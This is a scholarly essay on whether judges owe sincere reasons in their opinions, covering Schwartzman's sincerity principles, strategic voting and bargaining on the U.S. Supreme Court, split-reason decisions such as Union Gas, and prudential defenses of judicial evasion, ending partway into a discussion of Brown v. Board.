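Readers currently assume that judges believe the arguments in their opinions. Judges describe opinions as explanations of how they decided, and they protest when they suspect a colleague of not believing his own argument. But courts could change this convention by printing a notice on every opinion that its arguments need not reflect the judges' views. An argument the judges didn't believe would then deceive nobody who had read the notice, and the objection that insincere opinions are lies would lose most of its force. Most people would still object to the notice,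 but they would need a reason other than the wrong of lying, such as that courts owe the public an argument at least one of the judges accepts.

The ban on lying also doesn't require judges to give reasons, since a court that announces only who won has told no lies. And the law enforces its rules against deception less strictly than its rhetoric suggests. In *Deception in Morality and Law*, Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin trace this discrepancy partly to the fragility of the norm of truthfulness and the need to reinforce it. Judicial candor fits that description well, since lawyers praise it constantly but no court punishes its breach.

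### Schwartzman's argument from coercion

Schwartzman tries to show that courts do owe the public such an argument. He argues from the fact that judges' decisions carry the force of the state to a duty of sincerity, using four principles that each set a necessary condition for legitimate adjudication. "Legitimate" here means morally justified in using force, rather than popular or widely obeyed.

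| Principle | Adjudication is legitimate only if the judge... | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| **LJ** (legal justification) | has a sufficient reason for the decision | A justification must exist |
| **PLJ** (public legal justification) | has a sufficient reason and makes it known to the people the decision governs | Publicity |
| **PJS** (judicial sincerity) | believes that a reason is sufficient and makes it known to them | Belief |
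| **PJS′** (revised judicial sincerity) | does what PJS requires and asserts no reason she believes insufficient | A ban on false additions |

**LJ** is meant to be acceptable to nearly everyone. It leaves open what counts as a reason, so judges can accept it whether they rely on a statute's text, its purpose, or the practical effects of a ruling. The reason must be good enough to show that the decision is correct, but it need not be the best one.

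Schwartzman gives four grounds for LJ. First, people who choose to go to court present arguments and expect the judge to weigh them. If they had wanted an arbitrary answer, they could have drawn lots. Second, other parties did not choose to be in court, and imposing a decision on them without reason is a form of oppression. Third, precedent extends the decision to people who were never in the courtroom. Fourth, all of these people can understand and respond to reasons, so an official who coerces them without adequate reasons fails to respect that capacity.

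Even a requirement as modest as LJ may be too strong. If a sufficient reason must show that the decision is correct, every incorrect decision is illegitimate. Fallon notes that people do not use "illegitimate" this way, since a judicial decision can be wrong without deserving to be condemned as illegitimate. Schwartzman accepts part of this consequence. He writes that a conscientious judge whose reasoning fails may deserve praise but has not justified her use of authority. It would be more plausible to say that such a judge acted legitimately but made a mistake. LJ would then have to be weakened to require only reasons that a competent judge could responsibly think sufficient.

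**PLJ** requires the judge to publish her reason. Immanuel Kant proposed a test of hypothetical publicity, under which an action is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. A judge who followed the principle "criminal defendants always lose" would fail this test, because nobody would tolerate his verdicts once they knew his principle. But it is hard to say how much imagined opposition a principle must survive. Schwartzman therefore requires actual publicity, in the weak sense that anyone who wants to read the reason can.

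One argument that judges owe their real reasons is based on respect. People cannot assess or accept a justification that a judge keeps to herself. A Canadian judge quoted in *Dialogues About Justice* (2016) said that judges acknowledge people's intrinsic worth and their claim to dignified treatment by giving public reasons. He also called these reasons "the primary accountability mechanism for those in the judging business", because they expose judges to criticism from journalists, lawyers, politicians and colleagues.

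The other argument is that publicity improves decisions. Schwartzman expects judges who anticipate criticism to take more care, and expects critics to catch the most obvious errors and prejudices. Judges also rely largely on what the parties tell them, and readers who know the reasoning can point out what it overlooked. A good criticism may succeed on appeal or in a later case. Schwartzman cites William Richman and William Reynolds, who called the federal appeals courts' unpublished opinions "dreadful in quality" and blamed this mainly on a lack of accountability. Their complaint supports publication, but it does not bear on whether the published reasons must be sincere.

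Rawls's publicity principle supports the same step. On Fallon's account, it requires officials, and judges especially, to disclose the terms on which they exercise public power. Its rationale is that free citizens should be able to see how they are governed and decide whether they can accept it.

PLJ, as Schwartzman formulates it, makes publicity a condition of legitimacy without an exception for small decisions, so it seems to make much ordinary judging illegitimate. Schwartzman illustrates LJ with a trial judge who rules on a lawyer's objection by saying only "sustained". She satisfies LJ if she has a good reason in mind, but fails PLJ because she never states it. The Supreme Court fails PLJ almost every time it declines to hear a case, and so do appeals courts that dispose of cases without an opinion. Schwartzman could answer that the reason for a routine ruling is often obvious to everyone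 present, or that minor rulings require less publicity than major ones. He does say that the necessary level of publicity depends on the importance of the matter, and in summing up he calls actual publicity "important, if not necessary".

### Golding's objection

PLJ does not require a judge to believe the reasons she gives as sufficient, though she presumably does. The legal philosopher Martin Golding thought it "unfortunate" if a judge did not hold the reasons she gave, but irrelevant in an important respect, because "The justifiability of the decision depends on how well the decision is reasoned." Similarly, a proof in geometry is no worse if the person who wrote it doubted one of the steps.

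The objection has support in moral philosophy. Fallon cites T. M. Scanlon's distinction between a person's motives for an action and the considerations that determine whether it is permissible. If a man pulls a child out of a river only because he hopes for a reward, we may think less of him, but he was right to pull her out. A critic who takes this view of courts will care much more about whether their decisions are correct and justifiable than about what judges privately think.

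Schwartzman concedes that a judge can satisfy either PLJ or PJS without satisfying the other. She satisfies only PLJ if she publishes a sound argument that she thinks is bad, and only PJS if she publishes a bad argument that she thinks is sound. He still gives two reasons for requiring judges to believe the arguments they publish.

His first reply is that a judge who believes her stated reasons is more likely to have given good enough ones. He calls sincerity a "subjective correlative" of the duty to have good reasons. A judge can assess an argument only by her own judgment, so the best she can do is offer one she believes is good enough.

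To illustrate the reply, suppose a judge considers ten arguments, five sound and five unsound, and assesses four out of five correctly in each group. She will believe five arguments, of which four are sound, and reject five, of which one is sound. The public will get a sound argument 80 percent of the time if she publishes only arguments she believes, but only 20 percent of the time if she publishes only arguments she rejects.

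This is a good reason for a general policy of sincerity. It assumes that the judge's own opinion is a useful guide, which is usually true of trained lawyers. A judge with an eccentric theory of contract might be an exception. If she sets her theory aside and writes the argument that nearly every other lawyer would accept, her disbelief is poor evidence against that argument.

A more serious difficulty is that PJS makes sincerity a condition of legitimacy in every case, which cannot be established by showing that the arguments judges reject are usually bad. If a judge publishes a sound argument that she wrongly rejects, the losing party receives a sufficient public reason, which is all PLJ demands. Schwartzman must still call the decision illegitimate because most arguments of that kind are bad. This is close to Shapiro's defense of a general rule and invites the same charge of rule worship.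 In a talk on the subject, Schwartzman acknowledged that his argument has two components, one about litigants' rights and one about how best to satisfy them. Sincerity enters through the second. He has given a moral account of why judges owe good public reasons, but his first reply supports sincerity only as the most reliable way to supply them.

Schwartzman's second reply is that insincere reasons block scrutiny. If judges publish arguments they do not believe, the public cannot deliberate about what he calls the "actual grounds" of their decisions, and the law loses the benefits that justified publication. Golding could answer that readers can examine a published argument without knowing who believes it, just as they can check the geometrical proof. That is true of the argument, but the court has used force against somebody and will do so again. Criticism of an argument that no judge accepted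 may have no effect on what the court does next. The second reply is therefore stronger than the first, though it raises the question of what the "actual grounds" are.

The step from PJS to PJS′ also depends on scrutiny. If a judge hides one reason she believes among four she doesn't, the losing party still has the justification he was owed, so he has little to complain about under the argument from coercion. But he might spend his appeal attacking the reasons she doesn't believe, and a lower court might apply one of them as law.

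### Belief in the reason, or disclosure of the motive?

Even PJS′ allows a judge to publish a reason that played no part in her decision. The judge who ruled against the landlord because she thought he was a bully satisfies all four principles if his notice to the tenant really was two days short.

By itself, the premise about coercion supports this result. The court used force against the landlord and gave him a sufficient public justification that the judge accepts.

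The premise about scrutiny does not support it so easily. Suppose the landlord appeals and shows that the judge miscounted the days. The case returns to her, and she finds that he did not deliver the notice properly, which she again sincerely believes is enough to rule against him. His criticism of the first reason was correct and may help other landlords, but it did not help him, because her opinion of him was deciding the case and he never had a chance to contest it. Given that chance, he might have shown that she had mistaken him for someone else.

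Schwartzman's own defense of LJ also suggests that judges owe their real reasons. He argues that litigants offer reasons because they expect the judge to weigh them, and that if she decides without regard to reasons, even the winner may see that something has gone wrong. But LJ requires only that the judge *have* a sufficient reason. A judge who decides out of dislike and then finds a good argument meets that requirement, although she never weighed the parties' arguments in reaching her decision. None of the four principles covers how she decides, which is what the litigants' expectation is about. The Canadian judge in *Dialogues About Justice* assumed something similar when he described the value of judges explaining "why we have decided as we have".

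Fallon acknowledges that concerns about accountability and publicity seem to require more than honesty. They might support a duty for a judge to disclose the moral or policy views she uses to choose between results that the law allows. The case for disclosure looks just as strong when self-interest influenced her. But Fallon does not endorse a general duty to disclose motives, because legitimacy also depends on whether courts make good decisions, and he thinks that forcing judges to lay out all their reasoning could sometimes make those decisions worse.

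Requiring judges to publish the *best* reason for a decision, instead of a merely sufficient one, would not close the gap. It would not expose the judge in the eviction case, because the short notice may be the best legal reason for her ruling even if it did not influence her. Schwartzman is sympathetic to the requirement, since public debate benefits from the strongest arguments, but he rejects it because it would prevent principled compromise between judges.

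For scrutiny to work, a judge must state a reason on which the result depended. If the judge would have ruled for the landlord had someone convinced her in time that the notice was valid, criticism of her published reason can change what she does, even if she also disliked him and never mentioned it. If she would have ruled against him anyway, the published reason protects the real one from criticism. This standard is stricter than Schwartzman's, because a judge can believe that her stated reason is sufficient to justify the result and still not meet it. But it doesn't require full disclosure of motive, since a judge may leave out feelings that would not have changed the result.

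Schwartzman could still prefer his own standard on practical grounds. A judge usually knows whether she thinks an argument is sufficient, but she may have no idea what she would have done without it. That is a reason to be cautious about blaming judges who get this wrong, but it does not make the argument from scrutiny fit the weaker principle.

### Five functions of sincerity

These arguments credit sincerity with five functions, and each asks something different of the judge.

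| Function | The supposed benefit | What it needs from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Scrutiny** | Others can find errors in the grounds of the decision and get them corrected | A published reason on which the result depended |
| **Respect** | People subject to force receive a justification they can assess, and no one deceives them | A reason she believes sufficient, and no attempt to mislead |
| **Restraint** | She cannot act on reasons she would be ashamed to publish | Refusal to decide on grounds she would have to hide |
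| **Guidance** | Lower courts, lawyers and the public can tell what rule will govern the next case | Willingness to apply the stated rule again |
| **Trust** | The public has good grounds for relying on judges | Good faith, including when nobody can check |

Guidance differs from the other reasons for candor because it depends more on what judges do later than on what they believed at the time. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Krotoszynski quotes, holds that giving a reason commits a person to deciding other cases within its scope the same way. A judge who privately thinks a rule is foolish but applies it every time gives much better guidance than one who sincerely announces a rule and changes her mind a year later.

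Krotoszynski's main examples of insincerity are largely failures of this kind. He argues that the Supreme Court states rules for when it will follow its own constitutional precedents and then breaks them more often than it keeps them, so lawyers cannot tell whether to argue the stated rule or the one the justices actually apply. The justices can then do as they like while appearing to follow a rule. But inconsistency does not prove that anyone lied, because the Court's membership changes and different justices may each have believed the opinions they signed.

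Krotoszynski's example of *Chevron* is better evidence that stated reasons can differ from real ones. Under that doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, courts were supposed to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, on the theory that Congress had left the ambiguity for the agency to resolve. Krotoszynski argues that this theory was a fiction that hid the several vaguer considerations behind the decisions, and notes that Justice Stephen Breyer admitted as much in print. A lawyer who had read Breyer would have known to argue those considerations as well as the official test, but relying on the Court's opinions alone would have led a lawyer to prepare for the wrong argument.

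## Opinions written for several judges

The judge in the eviction case sits alone, so it is clear whose beliefs her opinion should match. An appeals court decides as a group, and the author of its opinion must write something enough colleagues will sign. The law professors Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of judging are almost all about appeals courts, yet ignore that these courts decide as a group. The omission matters for candor because a judge who joins an opinion adopts sentences someone else wrote, sometimes to satisfy a third judge.

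### How a majority opinion gets written

After hearing a case, U.S. Supreme Court justices meet in private and take a tentative vote. If the chief justice is in the majority, he chooses who will write the opinion; otherwise, the longest-serving justice in the majority does. The author circulates a draft, and each colleague may join it, ask for changes, wait to see the dissent, or start writing separately. The author revises to get at least five justices to sign, because the reasoning binds lower courts as the Court's own only if five do. If no opinion on the winning side gets five signatures, the one with the most support is a plurality opinion, and its force as precedent is uncertain.

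Supreme Court justices behave as if it matters who writes an opinion. *Bargaining and Opinion Assignment on the US Supreme Court* (2007) considers a theory that every opinion must end up where the median justice wants it, which would mean that the choice of author hardly matters. By custom the chief justice votes first, but he can pass, see which side is winning, and then vote with the majority and assign the opinion. *Passing and Strategic Voting on the US Supreme Court*, a study of Justice Lewis Powell's notes of the meetings where the justices vote, found that chief justices do pass for this purpose and that it works. The senior associate justice, who has some chance of assigning the opinion, does the same. The other associates, who have little chance, seem not to.

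The best evidence about the later bargaining comes from justices' private papers. In 1964 the political scientist Walter Murphy portrayed the justices as shrewd policymakers who plan with one another's likely actions in mind, but he relied on selected stories. Epstein and Knight (1995), in *Documenting Strategic Interaction on the U.S. Supreme Court*, tested his account against the papers of William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall and concluded that it was largely right. They also cited a 1968 article by J. Woodford Howard, who claimed that almost every major decision of the 1940s underwent significant changes of vote or language before the Court announced it.

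The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The Inevtability of Strategic Voting at the Supreme Court* (2012), published the month after the health care ruling, cites Epstein and Knight's finding that in more than half of cases, justices changed their votes after the first meeting or the author changed the majority opinion to reflect colleagues' comments. Consistent with this, Forrest Maltzman, James Spriggs and Paul Wahlbeck found in *Crafting Law on the Supreme Court* (2000) that authors circulate more drafts when they face disagreement.

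The "more than half" figure includes very different events. An author who fixes a paragraph because a colleague spotted a mistake may believe every word of the new version, and a justice who switches her vote may have changed her mind. Perry interviewed people at the Court for *Deciding to Decide* and thought there was probably less bargaining over opinions than outsiders imagine, though more than over which cases to hear. His informants often described behavior as apolitical when it looked political to him, so interviews may understate the bargaining. The papers show that opinions change a great deal before publication, but they don't show how often a justice signs on to a reason she rejects.

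### Signing a reason one rejects

Schwartzman imagines a judge, J, whose colleagues K and L have written an opinion that rests on two reasons, R3 and R4. J thinks R3 is enough to justify the result, but he thinks R4 is wrong. Under Schwartzman's principle, J may assert only reasons he believes sufficient, so he cannot sign the opinion as it stands. He must ask K and L to remove R4. If they refuse, he must decline to join that part and write separately. Under the same principle, K and L may not drop R4 to win J's signature if they think R3 is inadequate without it.

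Fallon would let J sign. He thinks it is valuable for courts to produce majority opinions, and he thinks the duty of candor depends on the judge's role. In his view, a judge who writes for a fragile majority may include arguments that only her colleagues find adequate, as long as the opinion also contains arguments she finds adequate. A judge who only joins the opinion may tolerate arguments she considers weak or even fallacious, on the same condition. Fallon thinks it would usually serve no purpose for her to list every paragraph she disagrees with. He makes an exception for judges with a principled objection to a whole type of argument. Justice Antonin Scalia, for instance, refused to join passages that relied on a statute's legislative history, and his refusals showed that he applied his objection consistently.

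Fallon's position is convincing when R4 is only a supporting argument. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court cited psychological studies of segregation's harm to Black children. Some of the justices may have doubted the studies, but they could still have thought that the rest of the opinion justified the result. An informed reader would not assume that every justice who signed the opinion accepted the studies.

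R4 might instead be an independent legal ground. American courts generally treat each independent ground of a decision as binding, so R4 would control later cases. In Schwartzman's example, J's signature isn't needed to make R4 binding, because K and L both believe R4 and already have two votes out of three. But suppose the Supreme Court splits five to four and only four of the five in the majority accept R4. If J supplies the fifth signature, a rule he thinks is wrong becomes law because he signed the opinion. Fallon's condition would permit this as long as the opinion also included R3. Schwartzman's rule is better here, and J can follow it by adding one sentence declining to join the part about R4.

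### *Craig v. Boren*

Brennan's opinion in *Craig v. Boren* (1976) is the standard example of a compromise between justices. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at eighteen but made men wait until twenty-one. Under the lenient rational basis test, a law survives if it is a reasonable means to a legitimate end. Very few laws survive strict scrutiny, the test the Court applies to racial classifications. Brennan had argued for strict scrutiny of sex discrimination in 1973 and fallen one vote short of a majority. In *Craig* he wrote instead that classifications by sex must serve important objectives and be substantially related to achieving them. The beer law failed this intermediate test, which courts still use.

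In *Strategic Voting on Multimember Courts* (2000), Evan Caminker, a law professor who had clerked for Brennan, examines how a justice could reason his way to such a vote. He calls a vote sincere only if the judge would cast it when sitting alone. A judge votes strategically when she backs something else to get the best result her colleagues will allow. This sense of "sincere" is more demanding than Schwartzman's, since a judge who votes for her second choice can still believe everything she signs.

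Caminker simplifies the Court into three equal factions. Brennan's prefers strict scrutiny, Powell's prefers the intermediate test, and William Rehnquist's prefers rational basis. Caminker then offers two explanations for why Brennan joined Powell. Brennan may have expected the factions to keep their positions, which would have left the intermediate test with a weak precedent that a more conservative Court could later discard. Joining Powell made the precedent stronger. Or Brennan may have feared that Powell wanted a majority opinion enough to switch to rational basis. Joining Powell first gave him a majority for the intermediate test.

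In either case, Caminker would have Brennan consider both how likely each test is to prevail and how serious an error it would be. Suppose Brennan scores strict scrutiny as no error, the intermediate test as an error of 2, and rational basis as an error of 10. Compromising on the intermediate test guarantees an error of 2. If he holds out, he thinks strict scrutiny has a 20 percent chance of eventually winning, the intermediate test 50 percent, and rational basis 30 percent. His expected error is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, so he should compromise. With these scores, holding out makes sense only if strict scrutiny is more than four times as likely to win as rational basis.

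This vote was strategic, but it could satisfy both Schwartzman and Fallon. A law that fails the intermediate test also fails strict scrutiny, which demands more, so Brennan could believe that the failure was a sufficient reason to strike down the beer law. Fallon sees no reason to doubt that Brennan thought his arguments justified a test *at least* this strict. Brennan's wording fits that belief, since he wrote that classifications by sex "must" meet the test but never that meeting it would always be enough. Most readers took it as the whole test, as Brennan surely foresaw, but he applied it that way himself in later cases, so lawyers could safely rely on that reading.

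Brennan could sincerely accept the compromise because he favored a stricter test, which any law that failed the intermediate test would also fail. A justice who favored rational basis, and who thought the beer law passed that test, could not have believed that failing a harder one was reason enough to strike it down. Brennan would have faced a similar problem if the law had passed the intermediate test, because he could not have believed that was reason enough to uphold it.

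Powell's conduct in the case did not fit Caminker's model neatly. He joined Brennan's opinion but also published a short concurrence in which he expressed reservations about the standard and declined to endorse the label "middle-tier". This let readers know his position while Brennan kept his majority.

### Coalitions and trades

Powell was less open in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), on whether people can sue a former president for damages over his official acts. Caminker quotes a private letter in which Powell told Chief Justice Warren Burger that the Court might have no majority opinion if everyone kept to their "first preference votes". Powell offered to defer to Burger, Rehnquist and Sandra Day O'Connor. Caminker thinks judges widely accept voting this way to give the court a single opinion. Powell was insincere in Schwartzman's sense if he thought his second preference was legally inadequate,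 but the passage Caminker quotes does not show whether he did.

Judges can also bargain over results. Schwartzman quotes Wald's observation that a judge who might dissent in a close case may accept a result she dislikes if the majority avoids a rationale she dislikes. *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, by Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, presents a theoretical model which implies that such voting makes some courts look less divided than they are.

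Caminker's most extreme example is a trade across two cases. Justice Wapner hardly cares about a case on a police search, in which he is part of a five-to-four majority for the defendant. He cares a great deal about a case on a method of execution, in which he is in the minority. Justice Judy is on the other side in both cases and has the opposite priorities. Each agrees to switch in the case that matters less to them, so the first defendant loses although five justices think the police violated his rights. Caminker believes that explicit trades happen rarely or never, but that tacit favors may be common. Powell joined Blackmun's opinion in the tax case so as not to upset him while *Bakke* was pending, which looks like a tacit favor.

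One objection to such trades is that the published reasons hide why the justices voted as they did. Caminker answers that a strict demand for openness would also rule out the coalition-building that almost everyone accepts. That is a fair answer to a demand for full disclosure, but not to a demand for sincerity, because Brennan could believe that the reason he published in *Craig* was sufficient, whereas Wapner thinks the argument he signs about searches is wrong.

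### *Union Gas* and the cost of writing separately

In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.*, a company facing a federal claim for the cost of cleaning up pollution wanted Pennsylvania to pay part of it. Three justices joined Justice Brennan's opinion that Congress could allow such suits against states. Justice White cast the fifth vote, but he agreed only with the opinion's conclusion and did not explain his own reasons.

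White met half of Schwartzman's requirement by refusing to sign reasons he rejected, but he did not publish a reason he accepted. Under Fallon's rule on joining, White could have signed Brennan's whole discussion if he found any argument in it adequate. His signature would have given the Court a majority opinion, but nobody outside the Court would have known how little of the reasoning he accepted.

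Defenders of joining a colleague's opinion argue that separate opinions weaken precedent. Caminker says a fractured decision is less clear, less durable, and lacks a single coherent justification. Schwartzman replied that there was "simply no evidence" that more opinions would cause these harms. Judges in some countries with stable law commonly give their opinions one by one. Separate opinions also tell lawyers more about what each judge thinks.

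*Union Gas* is some evidence against him. The Court overruled it seven years later, in *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996), and Rehnquist, writing for the majority, gave as one reason that most of the justices in *Union Gas* had disagreed with the plurality's rationale. But the Court's membership had changed, so the new majority might have overruled a unified opinion as well. And if five justices never agreed on a rationale, it is hard to see why later courts should have treated the case as though they had.

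Schwartzman argues that judges expect their colleagues to disagree, and that one might doubt the value of collegiality if good-faith disagreement damaged it. But in informal conversations with Fallon, federal appeals judges described norms that discourage dissents, partly because answering a dissent makes work for the majority. They also said that a judge sometimes joins an opinion whose result she thinks is wrong, because a dissent would provoke the majority into stating a broader rule more clearly. These conversations show only that judges expect such effects, not that they occur. Fallon concludes that a judge who joins for this reason breaches her obligation of candor, though she may have an excuse.

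### Three judges and no shared reason

Sometimes a majority of the judges agrees on the result but not on a reason for it. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) illustrates this with a contract dispute. Suppose a bakery sues a café that stopped ordering bread after six months. The bakery argues that they had agreed by email to a full year of orders. It can win only if the emails made a contract *and* the café broke its terms by stopping.

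Judge A accepts both points. Judge B thinks the emails made a contract, but that its terms let the café stop ordering whenever it liked. Judge C thinks the emails were only negotiations and made no contract, but that the terms would have required a full year of orders, so stopping early would have been a breach.

| | Was there a contract? | Was stopping a breach? | Is the café liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
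| **Judge A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The café wins by two votes to one, even though two judges reject the argument that there was no contract and two reject the argument that there was no breach. Each judge has reasoned consistently, but the majority positions are inconsistent with one another.

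Suppose B writes the court's opinion and says there was no breach. C cannot join it under Schwartzman's principle or Fallon's looser one, because it contains no argument that C thinks adequate. If C signs anyway, the opinion will present a reason that only B believes as the court's reason. The same problem arises if C writes the opinion and says there was no contract.

B and C both believe that either the contract or the breach was missing, which is enough to decide the case. An opinion that gave only this reason would match their beliefs and comply with the letter of Schwartzman's principle. But it would be nearly useless to the bakery, which could not tell which part of its case had failed, and to other businesses that make deals by email.

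The court could instead vote issue by issue. The bakery would then win, since it has a majority on both points, although two of the three judges think it should lose. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that judges confront the problem openly and take a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges would consider, among other things, whether the result or the reasons matter more in the case and how serious the result's consequences would be. This solution is candid, because readers would know how the court got from three opinions to one judgment. But B or C might then have to vote for a result he thinks is wrong.

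White did this in *Union Gas*. The justices had to decide whether Congress had authorized suits against the states and whether it had the power to do so. Brennan's four answered yes to both questions. Scalia thought that Congress had authorized the suits but lacked the power, and White thought that it had the power but had not used it. The other three answered no to both. So each question got five yes votes, but only four justices believed, on their own view of both questions, that the company could sue Pennsylvania. White accepted the majority's reading of the statute and voted on the constitutional question alone, so Pennsylvania lost. He openly deferred to his colleagues on the statute and did not pretend to agree with them.

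A judge who thinks she should decide as she would if she sat alone could not vote this way. In *Deciding Together*, Kornhauser rejects that view of the role because it confuses an institution's aims with those of the people in it. Ogren raises the opposing worry in *Bargaining Our Rights Away*. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a court may use force only if its decision fits a coherent view of what the law requires. Each judge can have such a view, but an opinion that emerges from bargaining may express none of their views.

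In *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, Rich and Knowlton (2025) argue that inconsistency between a group's votes on the reasons and its vote on the result is less serious for a court than for other groups. A city council has to act on one and loses the other. A court that publishes separate opinions preserves both, because the result settles the parties' dispute while the votes on particular issues can guide later cases.

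How much these opinions guide later cases depends on the country. Courts in the United States usually count only the judges who supported the result. B and C agree only that "one of the two was missing", so the bakery case would settle very little. Canadian courts seem willing to count dissenters too, so A and B's agreement that the emails made a contract could become law there, even though the café won. Rich and Knowlton concede that the court as a whole has still, in a sense, acted irrationally.

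### When a court is sincere

A court can be sincere as a group only if it can both say things and believe them. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that a group can assert something through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for it. A court does this through the author of its opinion. On Lackey's account, a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive, but it is difficult to say what a group believes.

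Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, argues that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to upholding it as a body, whatever they think privately. This describes signing an opinion well. But it also means that a court could almost never be insincere, because the justices would create the court's belief by signing. Lackey objects with the example of a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous but agree, for profit, to maintain that it is safe. The company is clearly lying, but on Gilbert's account it believes what it says.

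Lackey therefore ties a group's belief to what enough of its relevant members actually believe. For a court, "enough" is most naturally the number of judges needed to make its reasoning law. A majority opinion implies that a majority accepts its stated reason as sufficient, and the court is sincere only if that is true. Justice Stanley Reed apparently joined *Brown* while still thinking the decision wrong, but by this test his vote did not make the Court insincere if the other eight believed what they signed. In a five-to-four case, one such vote in the majority would mean that only four justices accepted the reason the Court gave. If the other four in the majority did not know this, it would still be odd to say that the Court lied, because the fifth justice would have deceived them too.

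This test concerns only the claim that a reason is sufficient. Judges who agree on a sufficient reason may each have had a different motive for their votes, so the court may have no shared motive, and a joint opinion can seldom report one. The losing party still has an interest in knowing what each judge thought. If B and C write separately, the bakery knows that it can win by persuading B about the terms or C about the emails. If C signs B's opinion instead, the bakery will ask the court to reconsider the terms, even though C already agrees with it about them, and will never learn that C doubted there was a contract.

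## Evasive opinions that protect the court or prevent an injustice

Judges sometimes sign opinions whose reasoning they reject to win a colleague's vote. They also shade opinions because of how people outside the court will react. They may fear that officials will defy a ruling, or that an honest account of the law would send someone to an unjust death. The prudential defense holds that a judge may withhold or shade reasons when candor would do more harm than good, and some of its best examples come from the U.S. Supreme Court's rulings on racial segregation.

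### Candor as one good among several

Scott Idleman gave the fullest version of the defense in *A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor* (1995). He treats candor as one good that a judge must balance against others, including clear and stable doctrine, civility within the court, and public acceptance of its authority. In his view, public acceptance depends partly on unanimous or nearly unanimous opinions. MacDonnell (2020) reports in *Practical Truth* that Idleman found the usual arguments for a general rule of candor unpersuasive. Fallon cites a 2007 article by Michael Wells for the related view that judges should sometimes put public acceptance ahead of candor.

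Richard Posner, writing as a judge, said that judges like to say they just apply the law to the facts because this deflects the anger of losing parties and reassures legislators that judges are not competing with them. He called the habit unfortunate, but in a 2016 book that Fallon quotes, Posner denied that judges have a general duty of candor. He thought they should not lie, but could weigh the public's interest in candor against other interests.

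*Tragic Choices* (1978), by Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, argues that when a society can't keep everyone alive, choosing openly who will be saved makes it admit that it is ranking lives, while a disguised choice lets it go on treating every life as priceless. In the early 1960s, for example, a kidney center in Seattle had too few dialysis machines, and a committee of local citizens chose who would get treatment, partly by judging each patient's worth to the community. Many readers were appalled when journalists described the committee. A jury makes a similarly disguised choice if it acquits a man who killed his dying wife at her request, because it spares him without announcing that such killings are allowed.

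But disguising a choice also makes it harder for the people it harms to challenge it. The publicity about the Seattle committee embarrassed its members but also helped build support for a 1972 law under which the federal government pays for dialysis for nearly every American who needs it. If the committee had worked in secret, fewer people would have known about the shortage.

Nicholas Zeppos applied the prudential argument to statutes in 1989. According to Fallon, Zeppos held that a strict duty of candor would prevent courts from performing some important tasks in interpreting them. Legislatures seldom revise old statutes, for example, so courts adapt them to circumstances nobody foresaw and often describe the result as what the legislature intended. A judge who wrote that she was updating the statute herself would invite the charge of usurping the legislature's job. But she could honestly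 write that the legislature never considered the question and that she has chosen the reading that best fits the statute's purpose.

In *Insincere Rules*, the law professor Michael Gilbert argued that a judge's lie can promote the rule of law. Suppose, for example, that lawmakers want people to drive at 65 miles an hour and know that most drivers exceed any limit by ten. They can get that speed by setting the limit at 55, even though they don't want anyone to obey it. Gilbert thinks judges have an incentive to do the same because they rely on other officials to enforce their decisions and cannot review every lower court's ruling. A deliberately exaggerated reading of a statute may therefore bring practice closer to the statute's aim.

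Gilbert concludes only that insincere rules "may not be so bad". They harm people who follow them exactly. A lower-court judge who faithfully applies an exaggerated ruling will decide cases wrongly even by the standards of the court that issued it. That court must also guess correctly how far everyone else will disobey.

### Must judges lie to the loser?

The political scientist Martin Shapiro (1994), in *Judges as Liars*, thought that these accounts understated how much judges lie. (He is not the David Shapiro who defended candor.) He argued that every court must give the loser an explanation, and that courts in all modern societies say the law required the result, rather than that the judges chose it because society would be better off. Since judges do make law in some cases, they must deny using a power they have. "Courts and judges always lie," he wrote, because lying is "the nature of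 the judicial activity". He advised readers to stop worrying about the lying and argue instead about what law judges make.

"Always" is too strong even on Shapiro's own account, in which judges make law in only a few of their cases. In the rest, the law may indeed have required the result. Judges also don't always have to deny making law. Shapiro himself quotes, in a footnote, Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in a published opinion in 1991 that judges "in a real sense" make law, though they do it as if they were finding it.

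Shapiro also considers only two things a judge could say to the loser. The judge could instead say that the law left the question open, that she had to settle it, and why she settled it against him. He may be no happier, but he can at least check her reasons. And if four of her colleagues dissented, he would be unlikely to believe that the law left her no choice.

### Lying, misleading, tact and silence

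Prudential writers often defend several practices at once, and a good argument for one of them may do nothing for another.

| Practice | What the judges do | What readers are left with |
|---|---|---|
| **Lying** | State as adequate a reason they think inadequate | A false belief that the judges intended |
| **Misleading** | Write true sentences that they know will give a false impression | A false belief that the judges foresaw |
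| **Tactful omission** | Leave out something harsh or divisive and give other reasons they accept | A true but incomplete account |
| **Silence** | Announce the result alone | No account at all |

If candor means honesty, judges may not lie or mislead, but they may be tactful or stay silent. A silent court may still breach the separate duty to give reasons. The line between tact and misleading is hard to draw because it depends on what the judges expect readers to infer.

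### *Brown v. Board of Education*

The 1954 school segregation decision involved more than one of these practices. The justices first heard the cases in 1952 but could not agree. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who was reluctant to overrule *Plessy*, died in September 1953, and Earl Warren replaced him. That December, Warren told his colleagues that he saw "great value in unanimity and uniformity", according to Famous Trials' *Notes of Justices Concerning Their Conference Discussions in the Case of Brown*.

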